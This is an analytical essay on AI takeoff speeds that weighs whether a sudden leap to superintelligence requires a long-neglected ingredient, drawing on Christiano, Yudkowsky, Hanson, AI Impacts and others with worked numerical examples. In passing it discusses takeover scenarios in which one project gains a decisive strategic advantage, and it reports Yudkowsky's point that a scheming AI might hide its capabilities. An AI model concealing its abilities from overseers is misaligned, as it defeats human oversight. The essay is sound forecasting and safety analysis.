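# Does a Fast AI Takeoff Require a Long-Neglected Missing Ingredient?

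## What the argument says, and the terms it needs

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable than any person. Forecasters disagree about how long it would take, how smooth it would be and how much warning would come before it. In the most abrupt scenario, a system that had looked unimpressive becomes vastly superhuman almost at once. Some forecasters who doubt that scenario argue that such a leap could happen only if developers left out one decisive ingredient for years while developing everything else to a high standard, and then added it. They think this is unlikely because people are already working on every promising approach to AI.

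This argument combines a claim about what a leap requires with a claim about how research fields behave. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other.

The debate behind it began in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether a single AI might rapidly overtake the rest of the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, using "foom" as slang for this sudden rise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to the speed of takeoff. *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), and *Will AI see sudden progress?*, by Katja Grace (2018), both appeared on 24 February 2018 and were sceptical of sudden progress. Grace's piece opened a collection of arguments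 at the research project AI Impacts. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question in a series of dialogues in late 2021. The latest full defence of an abrupt takeoff is *Foom & Doom 1*, by the researcher Steven Byrnes (2025).

### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Hanson, in *How Different AGI Software*, describes it as near-human competence across almost the whole range of mental tasks that matter to an economy. He points out that this range is closer to the abilities of a nation than to those of a firm, and that a program that plays the board game Go covers a tiny part of it. Byrnes sets a higher standard. His AGI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help, and in 2025 he judged existing AI nowhere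 near that. The choice of standard affects any estimate of takeoff speed, because takeoff is timed from the arrival of AGI. A lower standard is met earlier, which makes the takeoff look longer.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) used the word for an intellect much smarter than the best human minds. Byrnes emphasizes how well such a system can figure out what it doesn't know more than what it already knows, so a superintelligence in his sense might start out knowing nothing about cryptocurrency and be an expert a day later.

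An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability that comes from AI improving AI. The engine is a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that makes AI better. Bostrom's 2014 book has a simple equation for the speed of the process, which Grace's reading-group guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, gives as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

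Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. This equation is true by definition and predicts nothing alone, but it separates two routes to very fast progress. A feedback loop increases optimization power, since AI contributes more and more of the effort. A missing ingredient lowers recalcitrance once somebody finds it, so the same effort produces far more improvement.

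Feedback loops are common and usually weak. Grace gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast as it would have. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement, and a search engine is far from that point. Forecasters disagree about whether AI would pass crossover long before, soon after, or long after reaching human level.

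### How long, how smooth, and who leads

A fast takeoff is a passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in days to months, though writers draw the line in different places. For Bostrom, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In a passage reproduced in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky has in mind "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". A six-week takeoff would therefore be fast for Yudkowsky but fall between Bostrom's fast and moderate categories.

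Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth instead of elapsed time. Takeoff is slow, in his sense, if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, notes that world output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes 19% growth a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. If the world economy went from 3% growth straight to 100%, takeoff would be fast by this test. If it first spent four years at 19%, takeoff would be slow, although the people living through it would not call it that. If output doubled in four years, then in two, then in one, Christiano would count the takeoff as slow, but the whole sequence would last seven years, which is closer to Bostrom's "moderate" than to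 his "slow". Gradualists and believers in sudden takeoff can therefore sound further apart than they are.

The test also measures use, which can lag behind capability. Yudkowsky objects, in Alexander's account, that regulators might keep self-driving cars off the road until after far more dangerous systems exist, and that a scheming AI might hide how capable it had become. Growth figures would then stay flat while capability climbed, and takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test even if the underlying technology had improved smoothly.

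Smoothness is separate from duration and needs its own unit. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a single advance that puts some measure of progress well above its earlier trend. Its size is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. If a measure has been rising by two points a year and one advance adds twenty, the discontinuity is ten years. AI Impacts finds a discontinuity of a bit over five years in the ratings of chess programs in 2007, and regards jumps of more than about ten years as rare in technology generally.

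The unit works only where there is an earlier trend to extrapolate. AI Impacts excludes measures that go from zero to something, such as the number of scooters of a given brand on the day the first one leaves the factory, because any first step from zero would equal infinitely many years of past progress. Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the measure. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The AI's IQ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but a plot of its effects on society shows a sudden jump.

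Progress can be very fast without any discontinuity. Suppose the first doubling of some capability takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first five doublings take 23 months, and the next five take 22 days. Capability grows 32-fold in those three weeks, yet no single advance breaks the trend. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes fast takeoff this way in its textbook, as growth whose rate keeps rising. AI Impacts agrees that such a feedback loop would "not strictly be a discontinuity", though it might feel like one. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a review of a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, Alexander compares this kind of growth to Everest, where every point on the face is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but one still would not want to ski down it. In Davidson's model, AI goes from 20% of human jobs,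 weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

Another question is whether one project pulls ahead of everyone else. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces Hanson's description of the standard story, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software architecture, applies it, and races past the world. People worry about this because it could give one party a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a position from which it could overpower all the others. AI Impacts holds that such an advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. Grace wrote in 2018 that the world could be taken over with no step change in anything, but that this seems less likely.

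Grace's looser version seems right, because leads and jumps can each occur without the other. If the last ingredient of superintelligence appeared in a public paper and six laboratories added it within the month, all six would jump and none would lead. In the illustration of the shrinking doubling times, a project 22 days behind the front-runner at the end is 32 times weaker, though neither has jumped. Hanson's small team needs both the innovation and sole possession of it for long enough to matter.

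### The argument, step by step

With these terms the argument goes through in six steps.

1. For AI to leap from weak to vastly superhuman, one addition must turn a weak system into a very strong one.
2. One addition can do that only if the rest of the system is already highly developed.
3. The rest became highly developed without the ingredient, so the ingredient was absent for years.
4. An ingredient that stayed absent for years, while so much work went into everything else, was neglected.
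5. In a field with many well-funded groups, valuable ingredients do not stay neglected.
6. So a sudden leap is unlikely.

Alexander illustrates what the argument takes to be absurd with a company that designs and manufactures more and more brilliant products but, through an oversight, has no sales department. One day the chief executive remembers to set one up, and the company goes from selling almost nothing to selling millions of units overnight. An outsider would see a vast and sudden increase in capability. But this could happen only if the chief executive had been strangely indifferent to profit for many years. Alexander uses the example to explain the view of Christiano, who expects AI companies to make any easy change that would greatly improve their products.

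Steps 1 to 4 are claims of necessity: if there is a leap, then there was a neglected ingredient. Step 5 is a claim of improbability, and step 6 inherits it. In the language of probability, if a leap cannot happen without neglect, the chance of a leap is no greater than the chance of neglect. Should the necessity claim have holes, the ceiling goes up:

chance of a leap ≤ chance of neglect + (chance of no neglect × chance of a leap without neglect)

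As a hypothetical example, someone who puts the chance of a neglected decisive ingredient at 5% and the chance of a leap by any other route at zero must put the chance of a leap at 5% at most. If the chance of a leap by some other route is instead 10%, the ceiling rises to 14.5%, most of which does not depend on neglect. Evidence that AI research neglects nothing valuable would lower only the original 5%.

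The usual rival explanations of a leap also turn out to need an ingredient, which strengthens the case for steps 1 and 2. One such explanation is an overhang, a stock of hardware, data or other components that a new idea could exploit at once. Bostrom suggested that a new human-level AI might read the whole internet quickly and so become much better. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one participant asked why a system that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet already, while it was less intelligent. Another replied that perhaps systems below human level cannot read in the relevant sense, but conceded that the sudden ability to read would then need explaining. AI Impacts makes much the same argument about hardware. If more hardware brings outsized gains cheaply, developers will have bought it long before AGI, unless a discontinuity in something else suddenly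 makes it possible to use the hardware that way.

Someone might challenge the argument at two points. The first is step 2, since the ingredient might be so powerful that it hardly needs the rest. AI Impacts discusses a version of this objection called "one algorithm", the idea that intelligence is conceptually simple and that whoever finds the key gets most of it at once. AI Impacts finds the "one algorithm" argument weak because society has invented many simple things and large discontinuities are still rare. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence unusually simple among innovations, and if very simple innovations also turned out to generally cause discontinuities. The second point is that the whole argument concerns a leap, which is a kind of discontinuity, so it does not rule out a takeoff that is fast and smooth, like the one with the shrinking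 doubling times. Concluding that there will be no fast takeoff because there will be no leap requires the further premise that nothing short of a leap is fast enough.

### A worked example with two parts

A hypothetical AI system has two parts, A and B, each at level 1. Developers double A every year for ten years, to 1,024, but leave B at 1. Then someone raises B to 1,024 in a single step. The effect on the system's performance depends on how the parts combine.

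| How the parts combine | Performance before | Performance after | Size of the jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weaker part sets performance | 1 | 1,024 | No finite number of years, since the trend was flat |
| Square root of A times B | 32 | 1,024 | Ten years of past progress |
| Average of A and B | 512.5 | 1,024 | About one year of past progress |

If the weaker part sets performance, ten years of work on A don't improve performance until B is repaired, and then the whole gain appears at once. The company with no sales department is an example. AI Impacts measures a gain in years of progress at the earlier rate, which doesn't work here because that rate was zero, so no number of years would have produced the gain.

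With the square root, A's growth raised performance by only 41% a year, from 1 to 32 over the decade. Repairing B multiplies performance by 32 again, so a single day brings as much growth as the previous ten years. With the average, A's growth alone roughly doubled performance each year, and repairing B doubles it once more, which is about one more year's growth.

The square-root case generalises in a useful way. Suppose B has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, so that performance is A raised to the power 1 − *w*, times B raised to the power *w*. If B is missing for *T* years while A grows steadily, and then catches up completely, the jump is worth

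*T* × *w* ÷ (1 − *w*)

years of past progress. At equal weights that is simply the length of the absence. If B has a tenth of the weight, a ten-year absence produces a jump of 1.1 years; if it has nine tenths, the jump is 90 years. So to get a jump above AI Impacts' ten-year mark, an ingredient has to have been missing for a long time or to matter more than everything else together.

All of this assumes that B arrives complete. If developers instead start on B in year ten and double it every year, performance doesn't jump. If the weaker part sets performance, the system doubles each year from 1 in year ten to 1,024 in year twenty. If performance is the square root of the product of A and B, and A also keeps doubling, annual growth rises from 41% to 100%. That acceleration might matter a great deal, but observers would have years to notice it.

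The example also raises the awkward question of who would pay to double A ten times while B holds everything back. There are at least three answers.

A may have buyers outside AI. Graphics processors, for example, improved because their makers could sell them for video games, whether or not anyone could get a neural network to work. In that case B may well be neglected, since the people who pay for A have no use for B.

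B may be absent because it is hard, even if nobody has neglected it. In this case, developers know that B is the obstacle and have people working on it. Meanwhile, they improve A because they expect to solve B eventually and want to be ready.

It is also possible that nobody knows B is missing. This is hard to believe if the weaker part sets performance, because ten years of flat performance would make everyone look for the cause. It is more plausible in the square-root case, where performance has risen 41% a year, investors are content, and nothing in the record suggests that it could have risen faster. B would then be neglected in the sense that it gets much less effort than its value would justify, though nobody has been careless. Such an ingredient could exist even if every promising approach has people working on it, since no one thinks of this one as promising.

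The more a lack of B limits the system, the bigger the leap when B arrives, but the harder it is to explain why anyone kept investing in A without finding out what was wrong. This makes the most dramatic takeoff stories less plausible.

### Neglect and difficulty

Step 4's inference from "absent for years" to "neglected for years" is the weakest in the argument. Something can be absent because nobody is trying to find it or because many people are trying and failing. Byrnes's example is the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that has carried a million-dollar prize for decades and remains unsolved.

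The two situations are different but can look similar. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that one competent group is working on B full time and has a 10% chance of solving the problem each year. The average wait is ten years, and there is a 35% chance that B is still missing after a decade, even though nobody has neglected it.

Suppose instead that ten groups work on the problem, each with an independent 10% chance per year of finding B. The chance that all ten fail in a given year is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. The average wait falls to about a year and a half, and the chance that B is still missing after ten years is about one in 38,000. A problem of this difficulty is therefore unlikely to stay unsolved for long in the crowded field the gradualist describes, where many well-funded groups pursue the same goal by different approaches.

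The result depends on the groups being independent. If all ten follow the same approach, so that they succeed or fail together, the yearly chance is still 10% and the average wait is still ten years. One can therefore infer little from the number of researchers without knowing how many different approaches they are trying.

How long an ingredient stays missing also depends on how hard it is to find. If the problem is ten times harder, so that each independent group has a 1% chance per year of solving it, ten groups have a joint chance of 9.6% a year and an average wait of ten and a half years. A single group working on the easier problem waits about as long, so the length of the absence does not show which field is crowded. To find out, one has to count the groups and look at what they attempted.

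A gradualist can repair the argument by dropping step 4, which concerns neglect, and changing step 5 to say that valuable ingredients do not stay *unsolved* for long in a crowded field. The repaired argument is valid, but its crucial premise claims much more. The fact that people chase profit and prestige is enough to show that obvious opportunities get attention, but not that this attention succeeds quickly. Byrnes relies on this gap. The ingredient he has in mind is the learning algorithm of the human cortex, which he says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out.

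The gradualist's better reply is that difficult problems tend to be solved in pieces. Ten groups that fail to produce a complete B in a given year may still produce a poor B, and people will use it. A reader who answered Byrnes in the comments on *Foom and Doom 1* thought "someone would have already found it" was the weaker objection to his case, and that the stronger one starts from what exists before anyone has a complete version of the new and more powerful kind of AI. If that is right, how long an ingredient has been missing matters less than the quality of its first working version.

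### Four conditions for a jump

The examples leave four conditions, and a leap from weak to vastly superhuman needs all of them together.

The ingredient must have been missing for a long time. If B had been missing for only one year in the square-root case, A would be 2, and fixing B would raise performance from 1.4 to 2, a gain equal to one year of past progress. An ingredient can be missing for a long time because it was neglected or because it was difficult, so evidence that a field neglects nothing does not by itself rule out a jump.

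The other parts must be unable to make up for the missing ingredient. This condition fails when performance is an average of the parts. In AI, things like speed, scale and the number of copies running might make up for a deficiency. If a system lacks some human knack but can try ten thousand times as many possibilities, developers may get the same result by brute force, and the later arrival of the knack will change less. Byrnes replies that this cannot be true of every ingredient, because something must limit the pace of progress. He does not see what could let a new kind of AI do impressive things and yet keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work.

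The missing ingredient must be quick to complete once someone has the idea. Suppose the first version of B reaches only 4 instead of 1,024. Where the weaker part sets performance, the system goes from 1 to 4. In the square-root case it goes from 32 to 64, which is two years of past progress. Further progress depends on how fast people can improve B, and a simple idea can take a long time to work well. A reply to Byrnes under *Foom and Doom 1* on the Alignment Forum gives the example of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks that learn to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. It argues that much of what makes LLMs work would fit in a 30-page guide, yet they took many years of research and development to reach their present state. The same reply suggests that developers might combine a new approach with existing LLMs, which would produce intermediate systems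 between weak and strong ones.

The rest of the system must also be ready when the missing ingredient arrives. Suppose B arrives at 1,024 while A is still at 1. If the weaker part sets performance, performance doesn't improve until A grows. In the square-root case, it rises to 32, far short of the 1,024 it would reach with a fully developed A. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, gives the current reason to think this condition is nearly met for computing power. ChatGPT came out five years after the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. Most of that time was spent scaling up, which has now been done. If someone invented a new paradigm (a new broad family of AI methods) in 2030, he thinks any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. But he guesses that the new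 paradigm would most likely continue from wherever LLMs stopped improving, at the same rate, rather than produce a leap.

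## The view that no promising approach stays neglected

Paul Christiano argues against a sudden leap on the grounds that if a goal is obviously very valuable, many people will work on it and try many approaches. As a result, he says, most progress in fields with a lot of spending and impact is gradual by most measures. One could tell the story of a decisive overlooked idea about fusion reactors, solar panels, rockets or semiconductors. If such ideas often caused leaps, the history of those technologies would be full of leaps, and Christiano thinks it isn't. He has heard no good reason why AI should be different, whereas he says such reasons were easy to give for nuclear weapons.

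### Why valuable goals attract effort

Christiano splits this view into two beliefs in a written discussion from September 2021, which he, Ngo and colleagues published as a transcript. The first is that making anything valuable generally takes a lot of work, which he calls a strong empirical fact about technology. The second is that more people work on things with bigger returns, which he calls a slightly less strong fact about sociology. He says the two combine "disjunctively", meaning that each counts against a leap even if the other fails. A decisive idea that takes years to turn into something useful won't cause a leap, even if everyone had overlooked it, and somebody has probably already found any idea that would be useful right away.

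So the best-known defender of this case considers the claim about neglect its weaker half. His other claim, that an ingredient still needs a lot of work after somebody finds it, also applies to ingredients that are missing because they are difficult to find. A crowded field might fail for twenty years to find one of these, and the claim about neglect would then not support his case.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about the Wright brothers. Yudkowsky thinks they knew something important that others had missed. Christiano answers that their aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered to anyone, and that this is closely related to why so few people were working on it. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, paraphrased Christiano's view as a world where nearly everyone knows where the treasure is and also knows that it won't make them rich. On this account,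 surprises are common in small fields because nobody loses much by ignoring those fields, and become rarer as a technology grows valuable and more people look for easy ways to improve it.

AI Impacts explains the economics by supposing that a gun would be a hundred times more useful if its bullets travelled at just over 500 metres a second than at just under, and that existing guns managed 100. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. When they succeeded, bullet speed would jump, but the much better gun would also have a much higher price, so value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons seem to fit, since they brought a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

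The mechanism depends on manufacturers knowing that the threshold exists and that they can reach it, because nobody will pay a hundredfold premium for a gun they have not thought of. And if the worry is that one system could overpower everybody else, value for money may be the wrong measure, because a superintelligence could do that even if it were extremely expensive.

### A slightly worse version comes first

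Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* adds that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, with almost as much effect on growth and military capabilities. The incredibly intelligent AI would therefore arrive in a world that had changed a great deal, and would have a smaller lead over what was already there. Christiano guesses that years, not months or decades, would separate AI that raises economic growth to 50% a year from AI that raises it to 100%. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce much of the essay with Yudkowsky's comments.

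He applies the same argument to investment. If someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that would merely transform the world. The earlier investor would get six months of "absurd profits", so investors who understand this won't wait for the more powerful AI.

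The same reasoning covers universality, by which Christiano means the ability to keep learning until one can do almost anything. He argues that designers will be trying to make AI useful all along, so if universality is so useful, they will build it in early, even if the system is slower or more expensive. People tend instead to imagine a weak AI as a handicapped human whose handicap shrinks until the AI suddenly becomes universal and takes off. One reader of the essay took his claim to be that the best available trade-offs improve gradually, and Christiano agreed. In 2018 he even suspected that people could already have built a universal AI but hadn't because it would have been really slow and universality wasn't important to performance. If so, universality was not a missing ingredient, since developers could have had it by accepting a slower system.

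Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, but denies that it must have nearly the same effect. He argues that an AI with nineteen of the twenty critical insights need not have 95% of the ability. He uses Bitcoin as an example, and suggests that no cryptocurrency released a year earlier used all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

Part of this disagreement is about what "slightly worse" means. Yudkowsky has in mind a system that lacks a part, and Christiano a system that performs a little less well. The two are equivalent only if the parts can substitute for one another. Christiano's argument about profits is strong once all the parts exist, because an investor with half the money can then build a smaller version of the whole system. It is much weaker for the moment when someone finds the last part, since until then nobody can buy that part, and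 the best system for sale may be far worse than the one that follows.

AI Impacts similarly argues that copying an AGI could amplify a leap that has some other cause, but that it is hard to see how copying could start one. Once one AGI exists, its developers could quickly run a huge number of copies, which looks like a leap in the world's total intelligence. But a new audio player can also spread to millions of computers, and on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

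### Secret sauce, one algorithm and starting high

"Secret sauce" is the usual name in this debate for a decisive ingredient of intelligence. According to the wiki entry *Secret sauce for intelligence*, people who believe in it think that progress comes in a few large lumps and that intelligence is simple and understandable. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano answers that this pattern doesn't seem common historically and that he sees no reason to expect more of it from AGI than from other technologies. To him, the closest analogies seem to be past applications of AI, which depended relatively little on key insights. When he asked believers for their best historical examples, Yudkowsky offered humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, the Wright brothers, the Go program AlphaGo, the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, and the transformer. These examples can't refute a claim about how common the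 pattern is.

The "one algorithm" argument, which AI Impacts finds weak, is a version of the same idea. AI Impacts lists some reasons to suspect that intelligence is simple enough for people to find it in one or a few steps. Evolution produced it fairly quickly. The mental moves needed to play Go might be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. And deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, might already be the algorithm and need only more hardware and adjustment. If deep learning is the algorithm, people already have the insight, which undercuts the case for a leap from a new one.

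AI Impacts argues against this by pointing out that discontinuities have been rare among the many simple things society has already invented. Someone who disagrees might reply that intelligence is simpler than any of them. But they would need an especially strong reason to think intelligence is the exception, and AI Impacts knows of none.

A reader of *Takeoff speeds* suggested a more precise version, in which people might be solving some crucial problem with an algorithm of the wrong complexity class, so that the work grows much faster with the size of the problem than it has to. For example, sorting a million records by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good algorithm needs about 20 million, so one idea makes the job 25,000 times faster. If the hardware were already sufficient, a similar improvement on a crucial problem could look like a leap.

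Christiano said he knew of no example with significant economic impact. If such cases were common, his view would probably change a lot, and even one would make him somewhat more sympathetic to fast takeoff. The reader had only a minor case from unpublished research. The reader also conceded that a problem many people care about will see such a jump at most once or twice in all of history. The reader thought these jumps were more frequent in problems that hardly anyone works on, as one would expect from the crowded-field argument. But the reader's scenario needs only one such jump, in a problem that hardly anyone works on until it turns out to matter for AGI.

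AI Impacts calls another route "starting high". A new kind of thing always begins with a step up from zero, and some of its properties may begin at a high level. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and it didn't have to be preceded by aeroplanes one atom wide. AGI may also start high on something that matters, for three reasons. It would be the first member of an unusually novel class. Fully developed AGI would be enormously powerful, so the first working version might be too. And AGI might either work well or not work at all.

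AI Impacts replies that wingspan is a typical example because it is unimportant. When something matters, people have usually already pursued it by other means. AI Impacts finds it hard to imagine an AI with some new trait that revolutionised the economy without causing a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have long measured and improved. So a technology that starts high on an important measure should also break some older and broader trend, and AI Impacts thinks such breaks are rare. Humans also show that lesser general intelligences can function. AI Impacts would take the idea more seriously if somebody found a technology that started high on an interesting measure without breaking any broader trend, if valuable technologies often started high, or if there were further reasons to expect AGI to do so.

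This reply explains where people would see a leap, but it isn't by itself a reason to think a leap is less likely. The reason to think so is that broad trends have rarely broken in the past, and the reply to "one algorithm" depends on the same fact.

### Whether the record of other technologies applies to AI

Bensinger and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued about this in the September 2021 discussion. Bensinger agrees that history looks like a well-designed game in which players gain small advantages, not a series of cheat codes that each make their first user invincible. But he doesn't see how that record could justify great confidence about AI. He compares relying on the record of technology in general to walking into a bookshop and worrying that it won't have your book because most shops don't sell books. He argues that physics doesn't depend on what humans find impactful, and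 that if a prototype of AGI is weak, this will be because of facts about intelligence and computing.

Shah replies in Christiano and colleagues that one can trust a pattern without knowing its cause. If new discoveries across many fields have very rarely had a large immediate effect, there is probably a reason, and one should expect it to hold in the next field unless there is evidence against it. He starts with a probability of about 5%, as if one technology in twenty had produced such an effect, and then looks for facts about AI that should change that estimate. For nuclear weapons, an entirely new kind of physics was such a fact. He sees nothing equivalent in AI, because he doubts that general intelligence is a different sort of thing from what neural networks already do.

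Shah seems right that a pattern with an unknown cause is still evidence. But his 5% is a starting point, and he didn't derive it from a count. Anyone who thinks present systems lack something essential should move away from it, perhaps a long way. Bensinger says he would not be puzzled by someone who gave 25% to a world like Yudkowsky's. He objects only to dismissing sudden AGI on the grounds that AI research is fairly efficient.

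Christiano himself took the possibility of a fast takeoff seriously. In the online discussion that followed the 2021 dialogues, he put the probability of a takeoff that is fast by his growth test at about 30%, and the probability of the kind of world Yudkowsky imagines at 10–20%.

### Detail, content and partial competence

Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as the heir to Robin Hanson's gradualism, but Hanson has a different reason for it, which concerns what intelligence consists of. Brian Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014, last revised 2019), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, quotes him at length. In his nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson never saw a choice of architecture (a system's overall design) make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He says that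 getting a lot of detail right matters much more in most big systems. To pull far ahead in learning, he adds, a project would need to excel at hundreds of separate kinds of it, which a small team could hardly manage.

The wiki entry on secret sauce compares two views of intelligence. It could be like a car, a single technology that a firm can specialise in, or like a city, a name for a whole collection of things. Hanson sees it as like a city, and adding one missing part doesn't turn a village into a city.

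Tomasik agrees with Hanson and adds that, in his experience of machine learning, the data matter more than the algorithm. Even a perfect idea can be published for years and change very little. Tomasik points to Marcus Hutter's AIXI(tl), a theoretically optimal design for general intelligence that would take an astronomical amount of computing to run. Using it would require vast hardware or approximations, probably both, and he expects either to slow things down.

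Experience with LLMs gives Hanson's view mixed support. One network design and one broad training method now produce competence in a great many subjects, which counts against the claim about hundreds of kinds of learning. But the competence comes from an enormous body of human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on content would suggest. That content is now available to anyone with a better way to learn from it, which weakens Hanson's case. A newcomer would still have to get the engineering details right, but would not have to accumulate the knowledge again. Christiano doesn't rely on Hanson's picture. He disagrees with many of its details and thinks they distract from the strongest part of the argument, which is that people will be trying hard to make AI useful.

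Tomasik also questions whether there is much precedent for Bostrom's suggestion that one missing insight might allow dramatic progress. Neural networks developed in stages, from the perceptron (an early one-layer network) through multi-layer networks and better training methods to deep networks. He guesses that the most groundbreaking advances in machine learning cut error rates by about half. Such advances can be very important commercially, but the takeoff stories require gains of many orders of magnitude. The internet, Facebook and Google's search engine changed the world through an accumulation of many improvements. He allows that nuclear weapons may be an exception.

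Tomasik also doubts that general intelligence works only once all its components are in place. Evolution has trouble producing systems like that, so human intelligence probably developed gradually, and engineers should be able to get partial AGI from partial versions of the components. Human workers and narrow AI (programs that each do one kind of task) can fill in for missing components until something more general replaces them. He therefore expects partial AGI to upend society many times before anyone builds the full version. Companies have a strong incentive to sell a system as soon as it brings modest gains, because even those may be enough to take a market.

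This is a good answer to the two-part example in which performance stays flat until somebody repairs B. In practice, people would do B's work by hand, so the system would be useful and widely used long before B was ready. AI Impacts gives the example of navigation. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so self-driving cars won't suddenly improve how well cars navigate.

It also notes a limit that seems important. Human labour smooths the rise in what a system can do more than the rise in how fast it can do it. If a computer is very fast but can't drive safely, nobody can combine its speed with a human's steering. The same would apply to an AI that thought thousands of times faster than people but needed a person to check every tenth step. The person would supply the missing judgement but hold the whole process to human speed. When the AI no longer needed the person, quality might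 barely change, but the speed could jump.

### Where a field begins and ends

A commenter on the 2021 dialogues raised what is probably the best objection to the crowded-field argument, which is that its conclusion depends on how one draws the boundary of a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight in the Wright brothers' time, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was a fairly busy field. When a startup beats large companies, a gradualist can say that nobody else was working on its particular problem, but would still need to explain why the field should be that problem rather than software as a whole.

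Suppose a small group invents "Technology X" and it quickly leads to transformative AI. A gradualist could say the theory still holds, because Technology X was neglected even though AI as a whole was a crowded field. But if the theory is consistent with that outcome, it can't be used to rule it out in advance.

Other participants defended the argument. One said that the boundary does not weaken it, because progress in a narrow field comes in jumps that average out in a broad one. Another argued for looking at all startups, not just the winners, since a few may earn high returns while returns overall are ordinary. Startups are also small compared with the world economy. The first defender noted that no company had gone from nothing to a trillion dollars in less than a decade.

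The critic accepted the point about averages but asked how they should be calculated. The Manhattan Project might look like a modest jump in military technology when averaged over everything armies use, but nuclear weapons turned out to matter far more than the rest. If a few innovations have most of the impact, averaging over many subfields won't remove the jumps.

The critic also suggested that the causation may run the other way, with the kind of progress available determining how crowded a field becomes. Fields with many small, profitable improvements to make attract more people than fields with a few large discoveries to make, because ordinary talent can contribute and the work pays. The crowd in AI is therefore evidence about the kind of progress available now, but only weak evidence about whether a larger discovery is being overlooked. This considerably weakens the inference from crowding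 to smooth progress. Crowding still makes it likely that somebody is exploring near any idea that people already recognise as promising, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone is exploring near the ideas they don't.

Christiano responded by repeating that his claim is about frequency. An approach that few people work on sometimes overtakes the best existing methods at a task people care a lot about, but he thinks such cases account for a minority of progress. He does not object to new technologies as such. He thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years, but rather unlikely that it would within five.

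### A steeper slope or a higher level

Turning an idea into a good implementation usually takes a lot of work, so the first version is often only slightly better than what people already have. The critic was therefore not predicting that Technology X would be superhuman immediately. Qualitatively new ideas would change the rate of progress more than the level of performance, so a graph of the best available performance would bend where believers in sudden leaps expect a step. Such bends are rare, so most progress would still look gradual, but extrapolating the old trend past one would give badly wrong predictions.

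Another participant doubted that new ideas even bend trends upward, because they often seem to keep an existing exponential trend going without making it steeper. The chip designer Jim Keller has described Moore's law, the long-running doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, as a series of techniques that each work for a while and then give way to the next.

Christiano thinks that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small area, nobody pays attention to it until it pulls ahead, but in a big area people notice and invest heavily well before that. He gives solar power, digital computers, deep learning and early automobiles as examples. In such cases, an observer can plot a continuous curve for each approach and estimate when the two will cross. He expects the same pattern if something replaces deep learning.

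This is a good reply to the idea that Technology X would come from nowhere, but it leaves the length of the warning open. A hypothetical calculation shows how much that can vary. Suppose the old approach improves by 40% a year. The time until the new one overtakes it depends on how far behind it starts and how fast it improves:

| New approach starts at | Yearly improvement | Time until it overtakes |
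| --- | --- | --- |
| A hundredth of the old level | 4-fold | 4.4 years |
| A hundredth of the old level | 100-fold | 1.1 years |
| Half the old level | 4-fold | 8 months |
| Half the old level | 100-fold | 2 months |

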